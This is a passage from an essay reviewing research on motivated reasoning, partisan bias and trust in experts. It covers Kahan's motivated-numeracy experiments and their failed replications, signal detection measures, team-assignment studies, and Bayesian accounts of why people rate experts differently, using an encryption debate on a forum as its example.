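The choice of abortion as the topic may exaggerate the effect, however. Whether to be pro-choice is largely a moral question, which a medical degree doesn't settle. Participants may have doubted the fairness of a researcher who disagreed with them without doubting the researcher's knowledge. The results partly support this, since agreement outweighed credentials most heavily in ratings of trustworthiness. An experiment that varied a researcher's factual findings, such as those on the safety of a procedure, would better show how people treat factual claims.

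Agreement mattered less when the experts were constitutional lawyers. In *Assessing the Credibility of Constitutional Experts*, Braman (2022) analysed two national experiments, with nearly 800 Americans in 2016 and nearly 500 in 2017. Participants read an invented news article about a proposed government action. In the 2017 version, President Trump was considering an order to cut funding to "sanctuary cities", which decline to report undocumented immigrants to the federal authorities. The article said either that constitutional experts agreed he had the power to do this, that they agreed he didn't, or that they were divided.

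Participants' views on the city's policy affected how they rated the lawyers, although whether the policy is good is a separate question from whether a president has the power to cut the city's funding. When the lawyers' opinion suited their policy view, participants had a 56% chance of calling the lawyers credible and a 13% chance of calling them not credible. When it didn't, the figures were 43% and 21%. In each experiment, about a third of participants said they didn't know.

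Education made a bigger difference than agreement. People with postgraduate degrees had a 77% chance of finding the experts credible when they agreed with them and a 66% chance when they disagreed. People who hadn't finished high school had a 21% chance when they disagreed. Strong Republicans were also less likely than strong Democrats to find experts they agreed with credible (45% against 64%). So people differ in how much they trust experts in general, as well as in how much agreement sways them.

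### Too hard on opponents or too easy on allies?

Biased assimilation could come from too much suspicion of opponents or too little suspicion of allies. Taber and Lodge's knowledgeable students spent extra time finding fault with their opponents. Braman's results look more like leniency towards allies. Agreeing with experts raised their perceived credibility more than disagreeing lowered it, and people who read that the experts were divided rated them about the same as people who disagreed with the experts did. Braman suggests that approving of like-minded experts makes us feel better about ourselves than condemning the others does.

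Moral conviction may increase this leniency. *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026), a two-wave survey experiment with American adults published in *Political Psychology*, found that biased assimilation was strongest when people held an attitude as a matter of moral conviction. The more they saw an issue as moral, the more highly they rated evidence and recommendations from scientists on their own side. The paper suggests that conviction makes people less critical of information they like.

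In the abortion experiment, by contrast, both tendencies were about equally strong. Compared with a researcher of the same qualifications whose views were unknown, a like-minded engineer gained about 1.1 points of trust and a doctor on the other side lost about 0.9. Researchers have used different issues, measures and kinds of expert, which may be why their findings differ. Either tendency produces a double standard, but people trying to correct their own would need to know which tendency was causing it. If leniency is the larger problem, a forum would do better to ask harder questions of the cryptographers it likes than to soften its criticism of the police.

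### Distrust of particular experts

These findings don't show that people reject expertise itself. *Does medium matter?* (2026), a paper in *Public Understanding of Science*, notes that trust in scientists has fallen among American conservatives while belief in science remains high among nearly everyone. *Seeing the same evidence differently* found little sign that disliking particular evidence made people's general attitudes to science and scientists worse.

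Both liberals and conservatives show this bias. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments, with more than 18,000 participants, that tested whether people rated otherwise identical information more favourably when it suited their politics. The average correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives. The effect was modest in both groups, and the difference between them was not significant. The experiments covered many kinds of political information, so they support a general tendency more than any specific claim about experts.

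In 2025, Rodrigo Reyes Cordova, a doctoral researcher at Sciences Po in Paris, tested whether an expert's field affects how people judge a claim. Dolan (2025) describes the experiment in *Liberals trust experts more than conservatives, but expert labels still matter*. Reyes Cordova asked 1,054 American adults, balanced by ideology but not nationally representative, to judge four claims about immigration and crime, taxation, genetically modified food, and climate change. He randomly attributed the claims to a specialist, to "a scientist" or to nobody.

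Liberals trusted every kind of expert more than conservatives did, but the gap was smaller for economists and agricultural scientists than for sociologists and environmental scientists. This fits the idea that conservatives are more comfortable with fields they associate with production and growth. However, an expert's field didn't consistently affect how accurate people thought a claim was.

Conservatives rated the claim that humans cause climate change as more accurate when it came from an environmental or agricultural scientist than when it had no source. If they had counted only like-minded people as experts, naming a scientist should have made no difference or lowered their ratings. Liberals' ratings of this claim didn't change with the source, perhaps because most of them already accepted it.

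The 2011 experiment kept the expert's credentials the same and changed the conclusion, while Reyes Cordova did the reverse. Their results are compatible. An expert's conclusion can strongly affect whether people accept the expert, and an expert's name can still make an unwelcome conclusion somewhat more believable.

Agreement on one subject can also influence trust on unrelated ones. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) let participants learn about other people's political views and their skill at a non-political task, sorting shapes. Participants thought politically like-minded people were better at the task, turned to them for help even when others had been more accurate, and were more influenced by their answers. Something similar could happen on a forum, where members know each other's opinions on many subjects. Members who agree with someone about surveillance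 may give that person's views on vaccines more weight than they deserve.

*Do Populists Listen to Expertise* reports surveys of more than 7,500 people in five countries outside the United States. People with populist attitudes, who tend to see politics as a struggle between ordinary people and a self-serving elite, were less willing to accept expert advice, though this varied by country and topic. They were more likely to think the advice was politically biased and badly reasoned, which accounted for nearly all of their greater reluctance. But stronger arguments persuaded them about as much as they persuaded everyone else.

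## Does protecting a group identity cause the bias?

Kahan explains the results of the 2011 experiment with invented book authors as identity-protective cognition, motivated reasoning whose goal is to keep a person's beliefs in line with those of a group they value. If Kahan is right, a forum member who dismisses police figures on encryption may be protecting their place in the group.

### Why it might pay to agree with one's group

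Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, set out the argument, which has four premises:

1. People depend on groups that share their moral outlook, both emotionally and materially.
2. A few factual questions, such as whether human activity is dangerously warming the planet, have become badges of membership in rival groups.
3. One person's belief about such a question has almost no effect on the danger they face or on public policy.
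4. Disagreeing with the group about it can cost a person trust, standing and economic opportunities.

If all four are true, each person gains by reading the evidence to suit their group, whether or not that reading is correct. But the public loses when everyone does this, because the country is slow to agree on facts that affect everyone. Kahan and colleagues compare the problem to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by putting another animal on a shared pasture and all suffer when the grass runs out.

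They describe a psychological defence that steers people away from beliefs that could alienate friends and allies. They don't think people consciously weigh this risk.

Two claims follow from the argument. The first is that group identity biases people's judgement of facts. The second is that better reasoners are more biased, because they have just as much reason to agree with their group and more skill at finding support for its views. These claims need separate evidence, because identity could bias everyone's judgement without biasing better reasoners more.

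### Do the premises hold?

Kahan and colleagues stress that few facts become badges of group identity. The American public isn't divided over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether governments should provide fire and police services. The theory therefore predicts selective scepticism, in which the same person accepts what experts say on most subjects and resists it on a few. But researchers need some way of identifying a badge besides noticing that groups disagree about it. Otherwise, it is circular to explain the disagreement by calling the question a badge.

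The premise that one person's belief makes almost no difference is plausible for climate change, since no single voter or consumer can alter the climate. It also fits the encryption dispute, because a forum member's opinion of police figures will hardly change European law. It is weaker for beliefs that guide decisions about people's own health. Someone who wrongly refuses a vaccine may fall ill as a result, so we would expect people to be more careful about vaccines than about the climate.

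Americans' behaviour during the pandemic doesn't fit that expectation well. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of 15 million smartphones a day in which partisanship predicted physical distancing better than local infections or deaths did. Either people thought their own risk was low, or they followed their party even when a mistake could have harmed them.

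The premise about the consequences of dissent has the least evidence. Kahan and colleagues write that the impact on a dissenter "could be devastating", but their experiment measured participants' politics and numerical skills, not whether anyone had lost a friend or a job over an opinion. A pastor in a conservative town who changed their mind about climate change might suffer badly for it, but most people probably don't discuss gun statistics with anyone who could punish them. Someone who posts under a pseudonym risks downvotes or a ban, but can open another account.

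Social penalties also depend on what people say, not what they privately think. A dissenter could avoid them by keeping quiet, or by repeating the group's view without believing it. Kahan's theory therefore needs a reason why people change their beliefs, perhaps that constant pretence is tiring and unconvincing.

There is some evidence that such beliefs are sincere. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, asked 1,344 American conservatives and liberals to judge 20 politically sensitive statements they were unlikely to have seen before. Rewarding accuracy did little to reduce partisan belief. That fits the theory, but people could also come to believe their side's claims sincerely without fearing their friends' disapproval.

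### The same numbers about skin cream and guns

Kahan and colleagues tested their theory in a 2013 experiment with 1,111 American adults. Participants took a nine-question test of numeracy, which is the ability and inclination to reason carefully with numbers. Each participant then read about an invented study and decided what its numerical results showed.

For some participants, the study was a trial of a cream for skin rashes. For others, it compared cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that hadn't. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, reused the problem and give its numbers:

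| Group | Outcome A | Outcome B | Share with outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream, or banned concealed handguns | 223 | 75 | 25.2% |
| Did not | 107 | 21 | 16.4% |

Suppose a trial of a rash cream records whether each person's rash got better or worse. People who used the cream were more likely to get worse: 75 of the 298 users did (25.2%), compared with 21 of the 128 non-users (16.4%). The cream can still seem to work, because 223 users improved and only 75 got worse. More users than non-users improved, too, by 223 to 107, but the trial had many more users.

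The researchers chose the numbers so that both shortcuts, comparing 223 with 75 and 223 with 107, would give the wrong answer. For other participants, they swapped the column headings, so the same numbers meant the cream helped.

They did the same with the handgun ban. When outcome A was a fall in crime and outcome B a rise, crime was more likely to rise in cities with a ban. Swapping the headings reversed the result. The arithmetic was the same in all four versions, so any difference between answers about guns and answers about skin cream must come from the topic.

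Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. Among the most numerate tenth of participants, 75% solved the skin-cream version, but only 57% solved the gun version.

Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on the skin cream problem, but not on the gun problem. Using a statistical model, Kahan and colleagues estimated that people who scored 3 out of 9 for numeracy were 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. For people who scored 7, the estimated gap was 45 points.

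Comparing these two levels of numeracy within each party shows where the wider gap came from.

| What the numbers showed | Gain from higher numeracy, liberal Democrats | Gain from higher numeracy, conservative Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The ban reduced crime | 32 points (±20) | 3 points (±16) |
| The ban increased crime | 11 points (±20) | 21 points (±16) |

Numeracy helped people much more when the correct answer suited their side than when it didn't. Kahan and colleagues call this pattern motivated numeracy. They think numerate participants made the effort to compare the proportions only when the shortcut gave an unwelcome answer, and otherwise accepted the shortcut's answer and got the problem wrong.

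However, the margins of error are wide. If the most numerate tenth had been spread evenly across parties and versions, each combination of party and gun result would have included only about 14 of them. An unexpected result also suggests that something other than party loyalty was at work. A participant with average politics and numeracy was 26 points more likely to get the gun problem right when the numbers showed that the ban increased crime. The researchers thought many people of all political views may have expected a ban to fail. That would be a bias towards an existing belief, which can occur without a group identity to protect.

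### Are better reasoners more biased?

Most later tests have not found motivated numeracy. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that participants read the numbers in a way that suited their politics, but did not find that numerate people did this more. A guest post on the website of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project (2017) questioned whether their study was a convincing replication.

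Kahan and Peters also argued that replications might be failing because they used small samples of whoever was easy to recruit rather than a cross-section of Americans. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand answered that objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023) by giving the problem, with the original numbers, to 2,355 people from a panel representative of the American population. They first checked with one of the original researchers that the panel was representative enough. They also published their analysis plan in advance, which stops researchers from trying several analyses and reporting the most striking.

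Each participant saw one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. This supports the claim that political identity, or something that goes with it, biases judgement. But numeracy helped people almost equally whether the answer suited their politics (0.111 on the researchers' scale) or not (0.110).

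On gun control, the original topic, the bias was about 19 points among the less numerate half of participants and about 2 points among the more numerate half. This is the reverse of the original pattern, although the difference between the halves could be chance. Only taxation showed a pattern like the original one, and that could also be chance.

Of the ten earlier independent replications that Stagnaro and colleagues count, one succeeded (in Australia), six failed and three had mixed results. One of the mixed results came from Persson and colleagues (2021), who published their plan in advance and tested 3,000 people. Yu and Opfer report that this study found no general tendency for numeracy to widen the political gap.

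Other methods have given similar results. *Do individuals selectively apply their scientific reasoning ability* (*Journal of Experimental Psychology: Applied*, September 2026) reports two experiments on how people communicate flawed scientific evidence about polarised topics. People who were better at judging the quality of evidence were still biased by their earlier beliefs, but no more than other participants. They also generally communicated the evidence more accurately and openly.

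The climate evidence is less clear. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* found that people judged evidence in line with their attitudes and that more numerate people were better at telling two invented studies apart. It didn't find that numeracy changed how strongly people's attitudes affected their judgements, but the data were too weak to rule this out.

Careful thought may even reduce the bias. *Countering identity-protective responses to climate change data* describes an experiment in which Americans studied a graph of yearly global temperatures. Some also read comments by President Obama or a NASA spokesperson about the data. Both liberals and conservatives showed signs of protecting their identities, but less so when they examined the graph closely in a setting that encouraged accuracy.

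The case that better reasoners are more biased is now weak, at least for problems like the one Kahan and colleagues used. In most of these studies, better reasoners were about as biased as everyone else. A technology forum full of numerate people should therefore make fewer mistakes with statistics, but its members may still be less critical of statistics they like. This evidence is about numeracy and scientific reasoning, not political knowledge, which was associated with more bias among Taber and Lodge's students.

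### Telling truth from falsehood, and favouring one's own side

Reasoning ability and bias can be hard to separate because both affect how often people are right. In *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, Gawronski, Ng and Luke separate them with signal detection theory, a mathematical method for studying how people tell signal from noise.

Truth sensitivity is the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Partisan bias is the tendency to set a lower threshold for accepting claims that suit one's politics. To measure them, researchers record the share of true claims that a person accepts (*H*, for hits) and the share of false claims that they accept (*F*, for false alarms). They then calculate:

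- truth sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- acceptance threshold: *c* = −0.5 × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. A high threshold means a person is hard to convince.

Imagine a forum member who judges 100 true and 100 false claims that suit their politics, and the same number that don't.

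| Type of claim | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Truth sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits their politics | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 |
| Doesn't suit their politics | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 |

The member tells true claims from false ones equally well whether the claims are welcome or unwelcome, getting 67% right in each case, but accepts welcome claims much more easily. The difference between the two thresholds, here 1, is their partisan bias. Comparing the member's accuracy on welcome and unwelcome claims would not have revealed this bias.

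Gawronski and colleagues ran four experiments in which 2,423 participants judged political statements without seeing their sources. Participants could tell true from false fairly well, but they also showed a strong partisan bias, which was unrelated to that ability. Encouraging people to reflect while they read made them better at spotting false claims. More confident participants showed more partisan bias. When participants decided what to share online, a statement's politics influenced their choices, but its truth had little effect.

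Gawronski and colleagues also cite a reanalysis of earlier data on real and fake news. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were better at telling the two apart, but were neither more nor less partisan.

Partisan bias can make people too sceptical as well as too credulous. Stanford University's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* describes research in which people were more likely to reject true news that challenged their politics than to accept false news that supported them. The bias appeared in both parties and at every level of education, and was strongest in people who were most confident that their own side was unbiased. Forum members who pride themselves on not falling for fake news could still be rejecting a lot of accurate news from officials.

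### Identity or earlier beliefs?

All of these studies compared people who already had political views, so party loyalty wasn't the only difference between the groups. Democrats and Republicans also read different news and know different things. Maguire and colleagues mention earlier work in which Americans' scepticism about COVID-19 closely followed their choice of news outlets. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, attributes partisan bias partly to the news people choose. A Republican who has read ten reports that gun bans fail might doubt one that says they work, even if party loyalty played no part.

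Maguire and colleagues found more evidence for the influence of earlier beliefs than for that of party loyalty. In October 2020 they gave 1,500 Americans problems about lockdowns, masks, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine, using the same structure as Kahan's. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers whichever result the numbers supported.

The researchers also asked whether a dry cough was more common with COVID-19 than with flu, a question they expected to be politically neutral. Averaged over both versions of the numbers, 86% of participants said it was. Participants seem to have answered from what they already believed. Each combination of party, topic and result had about 56 people, so the study could easily have missed a party gap of nine points on any single topic.

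Yu and Opfer's experiment with 1,000 Americans in 2021 also supports earlier beliefs as the explanation for the bias. When the researchers grouped participants by politics, they found no motivated numeracy. When they grouped participants by the results they had expected, numerate participants did better on results that matched their expectations and worse on results that didn't.

People's expectations affected their answers about skin cream as well as guns. About 57% of the people who saw the skin-cream problem had expected a new cream to be more likely to make rashes worse. Since no political group has a position on skin cream, identity protection can't explain this effect. However, Yu and Opfer hadn't planned this analysis, and participants got only about half the problems right, which is what guessing would produce.

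Some of the errors come from how the problem is presented. When Yu and Opfer showed the same figures as shaded lines of equal length, 56% of answers were correct, compared with 43% for the usual table. The lines helped equally on the skin cream and gun problems, so they made the task easier but didn't specifically reduce political bias.

Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the effect of political identity from that of participants' earlier beliefs about the topic. When they controlled for those beliefs, the effect of identity fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. Earlier beliefs had their own effect of about 6 points. Both seem to matter, but a short survey can't capture everything a person believes about taxation, so some of the apparent effect of identity could come from beliefs the survey missed.

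Kahan has argued that controlling for earlier beliefs can be misleading. In a passage that Maguire and colleagues quote, Kahan suggests that the wish to agree with one's group may cause both a person's earlier beliefs and how they read new evidence. If so, a study that treats earlier beliefs as a rival explanation will attribute some of identity's effect to them. But one survey can't distinguish a belief that someone adopted out of loyalty from one they formed after reading good evidence.

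Party support is easier to separate from values in Germany, where people with similar values may support any of several parties. Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, tested 446 people and then 1,359 on true and false claims about climate change, energy, migration and crime. They compared each person's accuracy when the correct answer suited the left with their accuracy when it suited the right. By that method, the imaginary forum member above would score 84% when the right answer suited them and 50% when it didn't.

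Bias was distinct from education and political knowledge, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain it. It seemed to reflect people's social identity and values, not just their party. People's bias on climate and energy was moderately related to their bias on migration and crime, so someone who resists unwelcome facts on one subject is somewhat more likely to do the same on another.

### Team Spain and Team Greece

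Researchers can remove differences in earlier knowledge by giving people a new identity at random. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) did this in two experiments with 1,411 American adults, reported in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes the method. Participants took a fake personality quiz that supposedly placed them in Team Spain or Team Greece, but the researchers had chosen the teams at random. Some participants had no team. Everyone then judged whether a series of statements were true. Some flattered Spain, such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece", and others flattered Greece.

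The researchers assigned participants to teams at random, so neither team should have known more about Spain or Greece, and they found no difference in prior knowledge. Participants still set a lower threshold for accepting statements that flattered their own team's country, even though that country had meant nothing special to them a few minutes earlier.

This is the best evidence that identity itself can bias people's judgement of facts, because differences in news sources, earlier beliefs or political values can't explain it. Comparisons between Democrats and Republicans can't rule out those explanations, however large the sample.

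However, the experiments can't show how much of the disagreement between real parties comes from identity. Party loyalties can last for decades and involve family and friends, which could make the bias much stronger. But people usually know more about their own country's politics than about Greek and Spanish Nobel laureates, which could leave less room for bias.

They also do not test Kahan's premise that dissent harms people socially. No one would lose friends for believing that the other team's country had won more Nobel Prizes. If people favour their team even when disloyalty would do them no harm, they may enjoy thinking well of a group they belong to. Identity could then cause the bias, as Kahan suggests, but for a different reason.

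Other explanations are possible. The quiz may have made people feel warmly towards a country and so assume it had done well. Some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for and answered accordingly. Paying participants for correct answers would help to show whether they believed what they said.

Participants also judged bare statements rather than experts. A forum member deciding how far to trust a police chief or an epidemiologist has to judge that person's honesty and competence as well as a single fact. The experiments make it plausible that feeling part of a forum would influence that decision, but they didn't test it.

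A small bias could also grow over time. Someone who accepts their group's claims a little more easily for ten years will end up with different beliefs from someone in a rival group. If a new claim from the police then seems unlikely to them, they may be judging it fairly by what they already believe. A ten-minute experiment would show only this honest reasoning, because identity would have shaped their beliefs long before.

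## Can it be reasonable to trust an authority on one issue and not another?

People who judge a new police claim by what they already believe may be reasoning well. Under Bayes' rule, the standard mathematical account of how evidence should change beliefs, a person starts from a prior belief, which is how likely they thought the claim was before seeing the new evidence. They then ask how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If it would be three times as likely, the odds on the claim should triple, so someone who started at 50% (even odds) should move to 75% (three to one).

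The same rule applies to beliefs about sources. When an expert speaks, listeners learn something about the subject and also something about the expert.

### Doubting an expert who disagrees

Suppose a reader comes across an unfamiliar expert who is equally likely to be competent, and right 90% of the time, or to be guessing, and right 50% of the time. The reader is 90% sure that a claim is true, and the expert denies it.

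A reader who is 90% sure that a claim is true, and who thinks a competent expert is right 90% of the time, should expect such an expert to deny the claim 18% of the time. Half of that comes from wrongly denying a true claim (10% of 90%) and half from rightly denying a false one (90% of 10%). A guesser would deny it 50% of the time. If the reader starts out thinking the expert is equally likely to be competent or guessing, a denial should therefore lower the chance of competence from 50% to 18 ÷ (18 + 50), or about 26%. An affirmation should raise it to about 62%.

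This calculation doesn't depend on what the reader wants to be true. Someone who is 90% sure of bad news should lower their trust in an expert who denies it, even if they hoped to hear that denial. The table shows the same calculation for readers who start with different beliefs.

| Reader's confidence in the claim beforehand | Chance that the expert is competent, after a denial | Chance that the expert is competent, after an affirmation | Reader's confidence in the claim after a denial |
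|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 26% | 62% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 10% | 62% | 26% | 5% |

The first and last readers hear the same words and follow the same rule, but form opposite opinions of the expert. Participants in a study by Kahan and colleagues divided in much the same way when they rated invented book authors.

The reader who thinks less of the expert should still become less sure of the claim, dropping from 90% to 79%. This resembles what Guess and Coppock found in their death penalty experiments, where people rated an unwelcome study lower but still shifted their views towards its findings. Thinking less of an expert can be rational, but refusing to change one's view at all is harder to defend unless the reader is certain that the expert is guessing.

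The reader's lower opinion of the expert should also carry over to the next question. If the expert makes a claim on which the reader has no view, the reader should think it 61% likely to be true after an earlier disagreement, and 75% likely after an earlier agreement. So an early disagreement can leave two fair-minded people trusting different experts on subjects they have never argued about.

### Believing a warning but not a reassurance

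Suppose an agency says "safe" in 95% of cases that are safe and in 85% of cases that aren't. If a reader thinks a case is 50% likely to be safe and the agency says it is, the reader should raise that estimate only to 95 ÷ (95 + 85), or 53%, because the agency would probably have said so anyway. But if the agency says "unsafe", which it does in 15% of unsafe cases and 5% of safe ones, the reader should become 75% sure that the case is unsafe.

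This reader has one fixed opinion of the agency and applies it evenly, though to an outsider the reader might seem to believe the agency only when it reports bad news.

A second agency might also say "safe" in 95% of safe cases, but in only 10% of unsafe ones. Its reassurance should raise the same reader's confidence that something is safe from 50% to about 90%. Anyone who checked only the safe cases would find the two agencies equally accurate. They differ in how often they would say "safe" when it wasn't true, and it is reasonable to ask this about a drug regulator, a police force or an intelligence service. A body that keeps secrets, or gains from one answer, may be more like the first agency.

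But readers can't use this arithmetic to work out which real agency is which, because they have to estimate the 85% themselves, and someone who dislikes the agency may guess high.

### Why experiments struggle to separate wishes from beliefs

The two examples create a problem for research on motivated reasoning. If honest readers with different priors rate the same expert differently, different ratings don't show that anyone is reasoning towards the conclusion they want. Political scientists call this observational equivalence, because two different mental processes lead to the same visible behaviour.

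Druckman and McGrath (*The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, 2019) reviewed research on why Americans disagree about climate change. They concluded that motivated reasoning could explain the evidence, but that another explanation fits equally well: people want accurate beliefs and differ in what they count as credible evidence.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, trace the difficulty of identifying such reasoning to two common experimental designs. In "outcome switching", researchers describe identical methods as reaching either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In "party cues", they attribute identical information to a friendly or an unfriendly political source. Both designs assign people at random, which normally lets researchers say what caused a difference, but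 here the assignment changes more than people's motives. For example, a gun-control supporter who reads that a gun ban increased crime may doubt the result because it is unwelcome, or simply because it is surprising given their prior beliefs.

That criticism applies to much of the evidence for biased assimilation, including the death penalty studies, the invented authors and the gun-ban numbers. The results still show what people do, but they are much weaker evidence of why. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (*British Journal of Political Science*, 2025) likewise finds that earlier work as a whole doesn't justify claims that partisan motivated reasoning is pervasive or inevitable.

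Measuring people's beliefs before and after they see evidence isn't enough to show whether they responded reasonably. Researchers would also have to know how informative the evidence ought to be, as Little and Nunnari (2025) explain in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* Someone who barely reacts when an agency says a product is safe might be stubborn, or might have good reason to think the agency would say so whether or not it was true.

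Researchers have two main ways to address this problem. One is to change what people want while leaving their knowledge alone, as in the experiments that put people in Team Spain or Team Greece. Vittorio Merola argues in a conference abstract, *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, that only tests of this kind will succeed, and that nobody had yet run a clean one. The other is to use artificial evidence with a known correct response. *Bayesian or biased?*, for example, compared people's final beliefs with those of an unbiased Bayesian and found that people who thought more analytically came closer to that standard.

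### News that should tell people nothing

In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), the economist Thaler removed prior beliefs from the comparison by making sure that every participant thought a claim was exactly 50% likely to be true. As the middle row of the table above shows, a reader in that position learns nothing about an expert's competence from hearing the expert affirm or deny the claim.

Participants first answered a factual question with a number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. One question gave the American murder and manslaughter rate in 2008, before Barack Obama took office, and asked what it was in 2016. Participants then saw a message that the answer was greater, or less, than their guess. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants didn't know which, and had to say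 how likely it was to be True News. Accurate answers raised their chance of a $10 bonus.

Someone who has just said that "higher" and "lower" are equally likely has no reason to trust one message more than the other. Yet the 897 participants who preferred one party to the other thought that messages favouring their party were about 9 percentage points more likely to be true. The bias appeared on eight of nine political topics and was larger among stronger partisans. It appeared again in a repeat of the experiment a year later with new participants.

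Thaler also asked neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. Compared with messages about those questions, people trusted messages that favoured their party about 4 points more and messages that didn't about 5 points less, so they erred by similar amounts in both directions.

The bias doesn't seem to come only from participants cheering for their side. Half of them could revise their original guess after seeing the message, and they were more likely to follow messages that suited their party. Someone who had already given a loyal answer for show would have had no reason to move further. Confusion about what a middle estimate is doesn't seem to explain the bias either, because Thaler found a similar bias among participants whose guess lay exactly halfway between their own upper and lower bounds.

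Thaler's participants came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 64% of the main sample preferred the Democrats. They judged anonymous one-sentence messages, and might react more strongly to a police chief. In the experiment, wishes moved trust by about 9 points. In the hypothetical table above, where wishes play no part, a strong prior opens a gap of 36 points between an expert who agrees and one who doesn't. So if people start from different beliefs, they could disagree widely about experts with little motivation to do so.

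### Does arguing make it worse?

Little and Nunnari wanted a test that used realistic political information, and theirs relies on the order in which people receive it. A rational learner should reach the same conclusion from the same facts in any order. But if learning that their own party supports a policy makes people want to approve of it, that news should have a larger effect when it comes first, because it can then influence how they interpret everything else.

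In one study, participants considered real ballot propositions, proposed laws that American citizens vote on directly. They saw reasons for or against each one and learned which politicians endorsed it. An endorsement from their own party affected how they said they would vote more than twice as much as a favourable reason did, but its effect was no larger when they saw it before the reasons. Participants apparently treated their party's support as information about the policy.

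The second study dropped the party endorsements and told participants to argue for or against a proposition. When participants learned their side after reading the facts, those assigned to argue in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those assigned to argue against. When they learned their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12%. Little and Nunnari suspect that people who know their side pay more attention to the facts that help it, although the difference in their memory tests was small and could be due to chance.

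If this carries over to forums, people who post may be more biased than people who only read. Someone who opens a thread about encryption to win an argument is much like a participant who knows their side in advance. The comparison is imperfect because forum members choose which side to argue, possibly for good reasons.

### Learning who is reliable

In *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) gave 3,682 adults in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom a 16-question news quiz, mostly on immigration, climate change, inequality and science. On topics where participants held a clear opinion, they were 18 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer fit that opinion.

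The 18 points could reflect wishes, prior beliefs or both. Someone who already believes their country has a great many immigrants will sincerely pick the higher figure. The researchers' model allows for both explanations, but they don't try to say how much each contributes.

A second round came closer to separating them. Participants retook the quiz, this time seeing a report on each answer, and they knew the reports were right 75% of the time. They had scored only about 50%, so they would usually have done well to switch when a report contradicted them, but they switched 31% of the time. They were also 3.6 percentage points less likely to give up an answer that suited their views than one that didn't. This small difference may not all be bias, since people who felt surer of the answers they liked had some reason to keep them. Most of the resistance was a general reluctance to change an answer,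 whether or not it suited their views.

*Facts Over Partisanship* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, reports three experiments in which participants saw repeated messages from sources on their own political side and on the other. Regular feedback let them learn which sources were accurate. At first they relied more on their own side, especially if they strongly disliked the other. With experience this bias shrank, and sometimes reversed, as they came to rely on whichever sources had proved accurate. Paying participants for accuracy did not change how they learned, which suggests that they already wanted to be right.

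Learning was worse when the reliability of the sources was less certain. This matters for forums because their members get good feedback on some subjects and almost none on others. If a security researcher says that a program has a flaw, other programmers can often check within days. If a police chief says that access to messages would prevent serious crimes, members may never find out whether that is true. Even members who are willing to learn could keep their first opinion of the police for decades.

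### How a layperson can judge an expert

Without feedback, people have to judge experts in other ways. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out five kinds of evidence that a layperson could use: the arguments rival experts give and how well they answer each other, whether further experts agree, credentials and other assessments by people qualified to judge, signs of bias or self-interest, and track records. Anyone can eventually check some expert claims, such as the predicted date of an eclipse, even though few people could calculate it themselves.

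Goldman was cautious about judging a claim by how many people agree with it. If a hundred people agree because they all follow the same teacher, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the teacher's word. It is stronger evidence if at least some of them reached the view independently or would have noticed a mistake.

Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, was more optimistic in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She argued that ordinary people with access to the web can judge scientists by their expertise in the relevant field, their honesty and their accountability to other experts. Conflicts of interest and a history of misleading claims are reasons to doubt their honesty. Scientists fall short on accountability if they avoid peer review or repeat an argument without answering those who have refuted it. Laypeople can then check whether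 the scientists who pass these tests agree.

In the encryption dispute, these tests favour the police on how investigations stall and cryptographers on how scanning systems fail. The police would also gain a power if people accepted that they need it, which is a reason to ask them for more evidence of that need. A forum member who reasoned like this would trust the police on one question and doubt them on another without applying a double standard.

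Neither philosopher counts an expert's agreement with the layperson as a qualification. By Bayes' rule, that agreement can still be evidence that the expert is reliable, but it is only as good as the layperson's prior belief, which is often not very good on technical subjects.

### Is it reasonable to trust one's own side more?

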